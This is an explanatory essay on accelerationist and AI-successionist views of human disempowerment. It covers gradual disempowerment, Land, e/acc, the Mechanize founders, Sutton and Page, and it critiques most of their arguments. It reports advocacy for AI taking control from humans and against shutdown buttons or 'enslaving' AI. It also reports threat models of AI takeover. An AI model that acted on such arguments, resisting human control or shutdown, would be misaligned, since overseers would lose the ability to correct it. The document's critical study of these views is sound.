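# Accelerationists and AI successionists on human disempowerment

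## What is human disempowerment, and who says it is acceptable or inevitable?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means that humanity loses the ability to steer its own future. Most writing on the danger describes a sudden takeover, in which a powerful AI system, or several acting together, outmanoeuvres the people in charge. A slower version, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, needs no takeover. Companies, governments and audiences replace people with AI one task at a time because it is better or cheaper, and people end up with little say over the economy, the culture and the state they live in.

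The researchers who named human disempowerment regard it as a catastrophe, but some technologists and philosophers do not. A few of them think nobody can stop it, others think nobody needs to, and others still think people should be glad to hand the world over to AI. In AI succession, AI takes humanity's leading place or replaces humanity entirely. Successionism is the view that this would be acceptable or good.

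### The thesis in six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument in six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human labour and thought in order to run.
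3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results can drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If enough of them go wrong together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and may in the end be unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

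The argument depends mostly on the second half of claim 2, implicit alignment, which is the idea that institutions tend to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes and consent. ("Alignment" here means only the degree to which a system gives people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues set aside whether the system is just.) In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, truckers and baristas, most of them looking after their own interests, keep a long supply chain going. The customer has money to spend mainly because some employer needs the customer's work. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending comes to about 70%. So the economy is mostly people making things for other people, and it doesn't require anyone to be benevolent. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this is easy to overlook because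 no one has ever seen an economy without it.

Governments similarly depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders and who might refuse. Rentier states partly show what happens when this dependence weakens. They live on oil revenue or similar income more than on taxes, so they can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and have less reason to listen to everybody else. Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Ideas and customs have so far needed people to keep them going, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems come to write, select and pass on most of what circulates, an ideology could do people great harm and still spread.

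Earlier machines, such as the power loom and the calculator, took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into other work. AI may be a better substitute for people across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave them nowhere to move to. Firms that insist on close human oversight would then lose ground to firms that do not. Once a job looks likely to be automated, people stop training for it and employers stop paying for the training, which speeds up the replacement. Wages may give poor warning of this. In a simplified model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise for a time as automation advances, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks.

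Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may fail to keep each other in check. For example, they say that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem without solving it. People who live on state payments no longer fund the state, so the government has less reason to heed them and more power over them, just when it also needs fewer of them as soldiers and clerks. Institutions can also influence each other for ill as easily as for good. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to sway policy and public attitudes. And since the incentive to replace people exists everywhere at once, we can't count on any institution staying healthy enough to rescue the rest.

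This could happen without any AI system plotting or disobeying its owner, so Kulveit and colleagues hold that making AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. They add that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their argument is based on incentives and supported by historical parallels. They do not measure how far the process has already gone, but they call for better ways to measure it.

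### Relative and absolute disempowerment

How bad disempowerment would be depends on how far it goes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, but have less and less influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. These cultures are in some ways livelier than ever, with new tools for artists, knowledge spreading through digital media, and stronger ties between tribes, but they are marginal within the states that surround them. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position, flourishing but with little influence over the wider world.

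In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. For example, AI systems might use land, energy and raw materials more profitably than people can, and bid up their prices until people can't afford food and housing, even though the economy would look rich in economic statistics. Entertainment such as virtual worlds might still be abundant, even for people who couldn't pay their rent, because machine thinking would be cheap.

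Kulveit and colleagues judge some forms of relative disempowerment more harshly than others. They count the economic form as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chose. They say the cultural form is "not obviously bad in and of itself", though it would leave people less able to correct a harmful cultural drift.

Disempowered people lose control, which Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in levels. Someone under relative disempowerment might achieve most private goals, such as a good dinner or a long life, while humanity as a whole could no longer decide what its economy is for. Chin and colleagues also observe that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any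 AI gaining it.

### Inevitable, permissible, desirable

Jan Kulveit, the first author of the thesis, later wrote about the people who are untroubled by it. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) is an account of how ideologies spread that present the replacement of humanity as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable. Kulveit is no neutral observer and calls these ideologies false and dangerous. But the mixture is real, and it contains at least three separate claims:

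- **Inevitability:** humans will lose control whatever they do.
- **Permissibility:** it would not be wrong to let this happen.
- **Desirability:** the world would be better for it, so there is reason to help it along.

To call human disempowerment inevitable is to make a prediction, which could be true even if the outcome would be terrible. Everyone dies, but few people conclude that death is fine. Inevitability has some moral relevance, since nobody is to blame for failing to stop something unstoppable. But hastening an inevitable outcome still needs justification, just as it would if someone brought a person's death forward by ten years. And even if relative disempowerment were certain, absolute disempowerment might be avoidable, so there would still be much to contest.

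An outcome can be permissible without being desirable. Someone can think it permissible for a language to die out, if the speakers' children prefer another, without thinking that this improves the world. Desirability doesn't settle permissibility either, because an outcome might be better on the whole and still be something that a handful of engineers have no right to impose on everyone else. There is also some tension between calling an outcome desirable and calling it inevitable, since anyone who urges people to build a *good* successor must believe that what people do now affects what comes.

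These claims are easy to confuse with each other and with similar claims. For example, Kulveit's essay quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the coming technological revolution or wait for others to start it. This is a claim about technology, and it supports a claim about human control only when combined with a further premise, something like the gradual disempowerment thesis.

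### What would be handed over

"Succession" is ambiguous too. Laine separates two views in a series of essays on alignment and succession, published in the AI newsletter *No Set Gauge* from about mid-2026. Control successionism is the view that humans should not steer the future. The mild form, which Laine finds reasonable, is only that AI may make better institutions possible, perhaps incorruptible ones. The strong form is that humans should not be the ones who choose and judge, even about their own lives. Experiential successionism concerns whose experiences give the world its value. It is the view that a universe with AI minds but no humans or other organic life could be as good as ours or better.

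Someone can hold either view without the other. One person might want wise machines to govern a world full of contented people, which accepts control successionism and so welcomes relative disempowerment. Another might think that digital minds could matter as much as human ones but insist that humans decide whether and when to make way. The experiential view also depends on AI systems being able to have experiences, while the control view does not. If AI systems can't have experiences, nothing goes well for anyone in a world of machines alone.

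A LessWrong post, *a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin*, uses slightly different categories. Strong successionism accepts the destruction of human civilisation as the next step in evolution, while weak successionism accepts the dominance of AI so long as humans survive. The post's example of the weak form is Geoffrey Hinton's proposal for "maternal" AI, which would look after people much as a mother looks after a child. Hinton is among the best-known scientists to warn about AI, so the weak category includes people who are trying to save humanity.

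### Who holds which claim

Five names recur in the debate over whether human disempowerment is inevitable, acceptable or desirable. The British philosopher Nick Land mainly argues that it is inevitable. He is behind accelerationism, the view that people should speed up the joint growth of capitalism and technology. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the name Beff Jezos, considers it both inevitable and desirable. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he has faith in a cosmic drive toward greater intelligence, wants people to assist it, and writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, considers it acceptable on one condition. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an essay excerpted in Slashdot's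 *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, that if humans really were holding the universe back, their end "would be OK". The physicist Max Tegmark remembers Google co-founder Larry Page calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella also considers it desirable, but only if humans give way to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that, in words the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces from a press report, "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" determine the future of life.

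Faggella's definition is about who decides, so by itself it is a form of control successionism. It leaves open whether any humans would still exist.

### How common are these views?

Nobody knows how many people consider human disempowerment acceptable or inevitable. The best-documented gathering on the subject is "Worthy Successor", an invitation-only symposium that Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. A Vox reporter attended on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came, as did people from think tanks that help shape US government policy on AI. One researcher from a major AI company told her that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because AI learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. A biologist hoped for a merger of humans and machines that only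 a select group would get through. An earlier event of the same name was held in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge.

Not everyone at the New York event agreed with successionism. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. Not all the guests accepted the label "successionist" either. Some wanted to improve the human species and keep some version of it going.

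Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, told the Journal that the number of people who think humans should get out of AI's way "is small", but that they occupy "stations of great influence". He also said such talk was a staple of dinners and parties among AI researchers. Both could be true, since people may voice views at dinner that they don't hold. Lanier's remark is the closest thing to an estimate of how many people hold this view, but it is one man's impression, and Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes him as an outspoken critic of Silicon Valley.

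The evidence is anecdotal. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers, or anyone else, on whether they would accept succession. Survey questions about whether AI is dangerous or moving too fast don't measure acceptance, because a person can expect a disaster without approving of it.

Public sympathy for e/acc is also weak evidence that someone supports control successionism. Vox counts the investor Marc Andreessen among e/acc's prominent supporters because he named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". But in a passage of his manifesto that Kulveit quotes, Andreessen writes that humans will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which is close to the opposite of control successionism.

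Successionists might still matter even if they are few. A podcast summary by Qureshi reports one guest's argument that very few people have the skill to build the most advanced AI, so their private beliefs can influence decisions that affect a whole civilisation. It is less clear how far this applies to the best-known successionists. Page no longer runs Google, and Landymore notes that Sutton, though revered, neither makes the decisions at a big technology company nor designs its models.

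## Why do Nick Land and effective accelerationists think humans cannot keep control?

### Land's runaway loop

Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes capitalism as positive feedback between commerce and industry. In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. By contrast, negative feedback counteracts change, as when a thermostat switches the heating off because a room is too warm. Under capitalism, trade pays for better machines, the machines make more goods to trade, and each round is bigger and faster than the last. In Land's account, this loop has no purpose beyond its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

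Land had been working on this idea since the early 1990s, when he taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. In essays from that time, collected in *Fanged Noumena*, he treats markets and technology as a single process, techno-capital, that behaves like an intelligence. Markets resemble an intelligence in that they keep finding solutions nobody planned, because prices carry information about what people want and what is scarce, and money flows to whatever arrangement earns most.

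In "Machinic Desire" (1993), Land argues that this intelligence grows through human wants. He gives the example of a rich capitalist trying to double $10 billion. The second $10 billion can make little difference to that person's life, so Land thinks private greed is the wrong explanation for the effort. The capitalist has become a working part of the loop. Land expects even this part to disappear as finance is automated and ownership spreads across anonymous holders who decide nothing. He calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of human resources. He seems to mean this literally, but his argument about control doesn't require time travel, only a process that selects for its own growth and uses people as long as they are useful.

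Land argues in "Circuitries" (1992) that some runaway processes redesign themselves as they go and so escape the limits that would have stopped them. This is his answer to the objection that positive feedback eventually stops, as when a fire runs out of fuel or a financial bubble bursts. Capitalism offers some support for his claim, since it has outlived most of the industries that once drove it. But every redesign so far has kept human workers and customers, so its history is little evidence of whether the loop could run without them.

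In the 2017 essay, Land also argues that deliberation is slow, and that if events keep speeding up, a society eventually has no time left to decide anything. A public conversation about acceleration would therefore begin "just in time to be too late". This is a problem for legislatures, which can take years to pass a law about a product that changes every few months. However, people can also decide in advance. After the crash of 1987, American stock exchanges adopted rules that automatically halt trading when prices fall too far. These rules work in one of the fastest parts of the economy, without anyone having to deliberate during a crash.

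Land also defines capital in a way that protects his view from counterexamples. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing accelerationism that would speed up technology while leaving capitalism behind. Land dismisses it because, he argues, anything able to keep feeding acceleration must, "by essence", be capital. By that definition, even a society that successfully directed its technology would count as capital directing itself, so no evidence could show that people were in control.

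### What Land predicts and what he endorses

Land's best-known prediction comes from "Meltdown", a talk he gave at Warwick in 1994: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The talk includes a timetable, a list of thresholds that starts 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948 and ends at 2011. Each gap is half the one before (256 years, then 128, then 64), so the series runs out in 2012. The prediction had not come true by then. Land was more accurate about the general direction. He expected machine intelligence to come out of commercial competition while governments struggled to control it, which was a much stranger thing to believe in 1994 than it is now.

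Land also supports the process he describes. "Machinic Desire" calls for "ever more uninhibited marketization", and in 2017 he wrote that the point of analysing capitalism "is to do more of it". But it is odd to urge people to speed up something that doesn't depend on them. "Circuitries" contains a possible reply, that people are already speeding it up whatever they think, and their enthusiasm is another product of the loop. This removes the contradiction, but it also leaves people with no reason to take his advice.

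Land put it more mildly in October 2025, when he told Sobchak in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* that optimism and pessimism "don't apply here" and that "You can't command the process, but you can move with it." Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a repost of a New Yorker article, describes a party in San Francisco where the musician Grimes asked Land whether machines could serve human ends or would eat the universe. He predicted that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe "is more beautiful". But if AI can persuade people that anything is beautiful, their agreement afterwards is poor evidence that the outcome was good.

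### The e/acc argument, step by step

Effective accelerationists keep Land's loop and ground it in physics. Verdon, writing as beff, set this out in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. He starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter receiving a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself into forms that absorb more of it and give off more heat. Verdon infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy.

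Verdon then treats evolution as a special case, because things that copy themselves use up more free energy. He describes intelligence as a faster version of the same adaptation, since it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to resources. In his account, companies and states are "meta-organisms" that also compete, and markets move resources to the ones most useful to civilisation as a whole. He concludes that capitalism is a form of intelligence, an idea he credits to Land in a footnote.

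He next argues that nobody can control this system from above. Regulators see only part of it, they use models simple enough for humans to understand, and corruption at the top of a hierarchy damages everything below. He concludes that people should let the system adapt and help it speed up. E/acc has no allegiance to the human body or brain, because it holds that intelligence will have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars. Verdon calls this following the "will of the universe".

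### Does physics favour intelligence?

beff's notes derive dissipative adaptation from what they call the Jarzynski-Crooks theorem. The relevant result, which the chemist Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s, compares the probability of a physical process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forward)/P(reverse) = exp((W − ΔF)/kT)

Here W is the work done on the system, ΔF is the change in its free energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. W − ΔF is the work lost as heat. A process that loses 10 kT is about 22,000 times more likely than its reversal. So processes that give off a lot of heat are very hard to undo, which is why nobody sees a broken egg reassemble itself.

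In a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Verdon goes further and says that configurations of matter which dissipate more heat are "exponentially more likely". This doesn't follow, because the Crooks relation compares the probability of a path with that of its own reversal, not with that of other paths. Suppose path A gives off 10 kT of heat and path B gives off 2 kT. If the reversal of A has a probability of one in ten million and the reversal of B one in a hundred, then A has a probability of about 0.2% and B about 7%. B is more than thirty times as likely, though A gives off five times as much heat. To know which future is favoured, you'd need the reverse probabilities, which the relation doesn't supply.

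Giving off heat is also different from being intelligent. Verdon points out that people produce far more heat than a rock of the same mass, but so does a forest fire, which burns through a forest's stored energy much faster than the animals in it could. England's work may help explain how life began, but it doesn't show that the universe is heading for smarter civilisations.

Even if it were heading there, people would still need a reason to help. In a comment under the notes, one reader imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient on the grounds that the universe wants the nutrients in her body back. The doctor could be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that would not be a reason to refuse treatment.

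### What evolution selects

Verdon's case for free competition also uses a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. Roughly, natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate that depends on how much inherited variation in fitness there is within it. "Fitness" means success in leaving copies, which for a firm we can take to be growth.

Suppose half of all firms keep human staff and have a fitness of 1.0, while the other half automate and have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation the automated firms' share is 0.6/1.1, or 54.5%. After ten generations it is about 86%. This happens even if nobody wants to harm workers or decides that human staff should go. The arithmetic is sound, and this is the part of the accelerationist case that worries people who fear gradual disempowerment.

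But the 1.2 measures only how fast these firms grow. The calculation would be the same whether they made better medicines or saved money by dumping waste in a river. Fitness also depends on the surroundings, which include the law. A tax that cut the automated firms' growth factor by a sixth would bring it down to 1.0, and the shares would stay at 50% each. The firms could move abroad, so the tax might work only if other countries had one too. Getting countries to cooperate is a serious difficulty, but Fisher's theorem doesn't address it.

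The example also raises a problem for Verdon, who wants to preserve variety because it keeps a civilisation adaptable. By the tenth generation, the variance in fitness has fallen by more than half because selection has been removing the slower kind of firm. Unless new kinds keep appearing, unrestrained competition reduces variety, and a regulator who stopped one model from taking over the market might preserve more of it.

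Verdon's argument works better against central planning than against control in general. Planners lack the information to run an economy in detail, but people can limit a system they don't fully understand. Governments took lead out of petrol without being able to predict the economy, and a thermostat controls a room's temperature without a model of the air. Verdon also needs the system to be too chaotic for anyone to steer, yet predictable enough for him to know where it ends up. He could fairly reply that the climate is predictable even though the weather isn't, but then regulators can use broad regularities too.

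### The "zombie" assumption

Verdon wants to spread "the light of consciousness", so he cares whether the machines that inherit the universe would be conscious. Philosophers use "zombie" for a being that acts as if it were conscious but has no experiences. According to the notes, readers need not worry about zombie intelligences, because such intelligences would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones.

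Verdon offers no evidence for this. Earlier in the notes he posits, as an assumption, that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. But if an unconscious machine did everything a conscious one does with the same resources, selection would favor neither, and if it used fewer resources, selection would favor the unconscious machine. Verdon's claim therefore holds only if consciousness is either unavoidable in advanced intelligence or the most efficient way to get it. Either might be true, but human skills such as driving tend to need less conscious attention as people get better at them, which is some reason for doubt. If he is wrong, the process he wants to speed up could fill the universe with capable machines and leave no conscious beings.

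### Disagreement within the movement

Some of e/acc's allies don't accept that humans will lose control. Marc Andreessen, who has called Land his favourite philosopher, wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that people should keep the "techno-capital upward spiral" going forever. Land could almost have written that, but Andreessen wants the spiral to continue because he thinks people control it. The same manifesto describes humans as the masters of technology, which Land had already denied in nearly the same words when he called mankind a host and not a master.

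Verdon's position is harder to classify. In the Fridman interview he complains that large AI companies may be using fear of AI to win rules that shut out their competitors. Power centralisation came up again in his July 2026 conversation with the physicist Stephen Hsu, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, and in a debate that Andreessen's investment firm hosted that spring, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. In the debate, Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defended "d/acc", which would speed up technology more carefully to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control.

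Verdon's fear that a few companies will control AI seems to conflict with the claim that nobody can. His concern makes sense if small groups can control AI well enough to dominate everyone else, even though no one can steer civilisation as a whole. That seems plausible. But keeping power spread out usually takes rules, such as competition law, and somebody has to make and enforce them. Verdon also told Fridman that AI systems will eventually "make good points about how to steer systems in our civilization", so he does allow for steering, at least when machines help with it.

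### Is the future of AI already written?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for inevitability without using Land's philosophy or thermodynamics. They founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI models, and their essay, *The future of AI is already written*, ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but can't keep it from reaching the bottom.

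The main evidence Barnett and colleagues give is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole civilisations also develop in similar ways, as the Aztecs and the Spanish both ended up with irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional armies despite having had no contact for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventions follow once their prerequisites exist. They conclude that AI able to replace human workers entirely will follow too, because it will be much more productive than AI that only assists them.

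The examples show that a technology rarely depends on one inventor. Without Hall, we would still have cheap aluminium. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so their case doesn't show what would happen if many governments tried to stop everyone. The Aztec comparison is also selective. The Aztecs had no iron tools or wheeled vehicles, which is a large difference between societies that supposedly developed along the same path.

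Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They cite the spread of encryption software in the 1990s, despite US efforts to restrict it, and above all nuclear weapons. Nuclear power was easy to hold back, they say, because coal and gas do the same job. They accept human cloning as a genuine counterexample but note that it would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage.

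Nuclear weapons fit the rule less well than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Nobody prevented their invention, but only nine countries have them. Germany, Japan and others could have built them and did not, South Africa built some and took them apart, and no one has used one in war since 1945. Most countries gave up biological weapons under a 1972 treaty, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. People have been much better at limiting who has a weapon and how it is used than at keeping it from existing. Barnett and colleagues partly concede this by allowing that delay or regulation may be possible. That is a large concession about human control, because what happens to people depends on how widely AI replaces them and on what terms, as well as on whether someone can build it.

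Proposals to ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work, are a harder test of the Mechanize rule. In October 2025, the same month as the essay, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public supports it. The rule implies that such a ban would fail, because superintelligence would be so valuable. But supporters of a ban think that whoever builds a superintelligence will lose control of it and so gain no advantage. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back. Training the largest models also takes many specialised chips, which are easier to find than encryption software. However, AI just short of superintelligence would still be immensely valuable, and better methods will probably reduce the hardware needed. No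 such ban has been enacted, so nobody knows whether one would hold.

### What would delay cost?

Barnett and colleagues think full automation is both inevitable and desirable, so they want to hasten it, as does Verdon. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, gave two replies to accelerationists in 2023. The first is that evolution is no guide to what is good. It produced parasites as well as parental love, so the fact that AI would win a competition with humans doesn't show that it deserves to. Verdon could answer that he values growth and intelligence for their own sake, but then physics would no longer support his argument, and people who value something else would have no reason to follow him.

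Hendrycks's second reply is that delay loses little on a cosmic scale. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-year pause would take up one part in a hundred million of that time. If the pause lowered the chance of losing everything by just one in a million, and every year is counted as equally valuable, the expected gain would be a hundred times the loss. This is a strong argument against Verdon in particular, because his goal is to spread intelligence across the universe, and a decade hardly matters to that.

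This argument is weaker against the Mechanize founders, who point to cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would have saved a tenth of them, a ten-year pause would lead to 60 million deaths. People who mainly care about those alive now can't dismiss these deaths by appealing to humanity's long-term future in space, but they also have to account for the chance that rushing would kill the same people.

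Verdon could also answer that a pause might never end. He warns in the notes that trying to hold civilisation in a static equilibrium is "a recipe for catastrophic failure". With the figures above, a pause is worthwhile as long as it lasts less than a thousand years, but a permanent stop would lose far more than it saved.

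## Should humans step aside for AI, and is it speciesist to refuse?

Verdon argues from physics that people should welcome AI, while Richard Sutton argues from a forecast about power. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. On 7 July 2023 he gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying in July 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

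### Sutton's argument, step by step

Sutton has made this case several times. He gave the factual part most clearly in September 2025, in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview. It has four premises, of which the first describes the present and the others are predictions:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
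3. They won't stop at human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. He told Patel that some versions would be better than others, so to conclude that people should not resist, he also needs value judgements. He makes at least three across his talks:

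5. Humans aren't entitled to run the future just because they got here first.
6. Forcing intelligent AI systems to serve people would be slavery, which is wrong and would also backfire.
7. People can regard AI systems as their offspring, and creating them is a great event in the history of the universe, so people should be proud of it.

The factual premises are plausible but don't make succession certain. Countries can act together without a world government. After 1987, nearly all of them agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though this was easier than restraining AI would be because industry soon had substitutes. Premise 4 fits the relationship between humans and other animals better than it fits human politics, where the most intelligent people rarely rule. People also get power from property, armies and votes, and a highly intelligent AI system could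 still own nothing.

Sutton used to be less certain. In the slides for *Creating Human-level AI*, an undated talk from before computers beat the best human Go players, he gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040, and about 90% of ever arriving. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that panelists in Toronto in June 2023 agreed that history contains unforeseen downturns and that individual decisions can matter, which is hard to reconcile with inevitability.

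### From "will happen" to "should not be resisted"

Sutton's conclusion covers futures ranging from people with better memories to a planet without people. Even if he is right that some form of succession will happen, people can still resist the forms they think are bad, such as a takeover by force.

Sutton partly accepts this. He told Patel that people should try to make the future good, and that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". If he means this, it is a large restriction, because billions of people would have to agree or at least be able to opt out, and many would refuse. He can't promise that the change will be voluntary and also say that it will happen whatever people do.

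His other reason for openness is that the present is "pretty bad" and most people have little influence over it. Patel replied that someone in tsarist Russia could have thought the same and still wanted to know what kind of revolution was on offer. The fact that ordinary people have little influence is also a weak reason to give them less.

The slavery argument in Sutton's slides is more serious. He defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them, and he warns that superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent adversaries. He proposes that people share power with AI systems through legal and political institutions and include AI in their "circle of empathy". But by his definition, an AI system that has no will, or that wants to help, is not a slave. It might still be wrong to create a mind that enjoys serving, just as it would be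 wrong to breed contented human servants, but someone who believes that is free not to build such minds. The argument gives people a reason not to enslave AI, but no obligation to create AI systems and then give way to them.

In Premise 7, Sutton asks people to take "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees four great stages: dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life gives rise to designed things. He thinks the last stage is special because designers understand what they make, whereas parents can have a child without knowing how its mind works. But in the same slides he argues that AI researchers do best when they design only general learning methods and leave the rest to data and computation. Researchers who do this may understand their AI systems little better than parents understand their children. A later stage also isn't always better,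 since stars eventually burn out and nobody thinks that improves them.

### Are AI systems our children?

Sutton often compares AI to children. In the Wall Street Journal interview that Slashdot excerpts, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose charts of computing power appear in Sutton's slides, made the comparison earlier in the title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*.

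Most parents would be horrified by such a button, but they can do without one because a grown child is only one person, has roughly human feelings, and lives among police, courts and neighbours who can step in. An AI system might run as a million copies and have motives nobody understands. Switching it off might also be more like putting someone under anaesthetic than killing a child, since its owner could start it again. If the system had experiences, its owner would still need a good reason to switch it off, but preventing serious harm would be one.

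Parents usually make way for their children because they grow old, but humanity doesn't have to grow old. We wouldn't admire even talented children who pushed healthy parents out of their own house. Patel offered a milder version of the analogy, in which parents let their children choose a career but try to raise them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, but accepted that parents teach children general principles, which is roughly what many people working on AI alignment want to do with AI.

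Sutton also told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to see AI systems as offspring or as strangers. If it is a choice, someone who sees them as strangers isn't making a mistake, and the analogy can't show that people owe AI what parents owe a child.

### How far Sutton goes

It's unclear whether Sutton is recommending a world without humans. His slides describe AI systems that compete and cooperate with people while "conventional humans" become less important, which would be relative disempowerment. But he told Jacobin that biological extinction is "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". According to Rifat, he also said in 2023 that he wants freedom for some AI systems but not all, and named self-driving vehicles as an exception.

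He also doubts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to succession. He told Patel that they imitate people, have no real goals and don't learn from what happens to them. When Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because a system can work out the consequences without observing the world. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. None of his premises depends on which kind of AI leads to succession, so being wrong about language models wouldn't undermine his argument.

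Sutton hasn't softened his view. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that, at a conference in Shanghai in September 2025, he said organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI are stoking it. In his February 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, *The future of AI* (2026), he described AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, which people should embrace with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also argued for decentralised cooperation instead of centralised control motivated by fear or safety. He may be right that cooperation works better than domination, but people cooperate partly because each side can refuse, and humans might lose the power to refuse if AI no longer needed them.

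### What did Larry Page say to Elon Musk?

The charge that it is speciesist to prefer humans owes much of its fame to an argument between Larry Page and Elon Musk. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark writes that Page passionately defended digital life, Musk kept asking how Page could be sure it wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and Page at times accused Musk of being speciesist. Tegmark's is the most useful account because he published it years before Musk sued OpenAI.

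Later accounts differ on the date. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, which TIME excerpted, places the argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. International Business Times UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* notes that this conflicts with another account, and other press reports place the argument in that account at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. Slashdot's excerpt of a newspaper essay mentions a 2017 conversation, but Tegmark's book came out that year, and Landymore, drawing on the same essay, gives 2015. There may have been more than one argument, since Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house.

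The extract in Readly's *The control key* (2023) gives the insult as "specist", while most reports have "specieist". Isaacson writes that Page considered Musk's talk of a precious flicker of consciousness "sentimental nonsense". The phrase is Isaacson's description of Page's view, but Jacobin quotes it as something Page reportedly argued.

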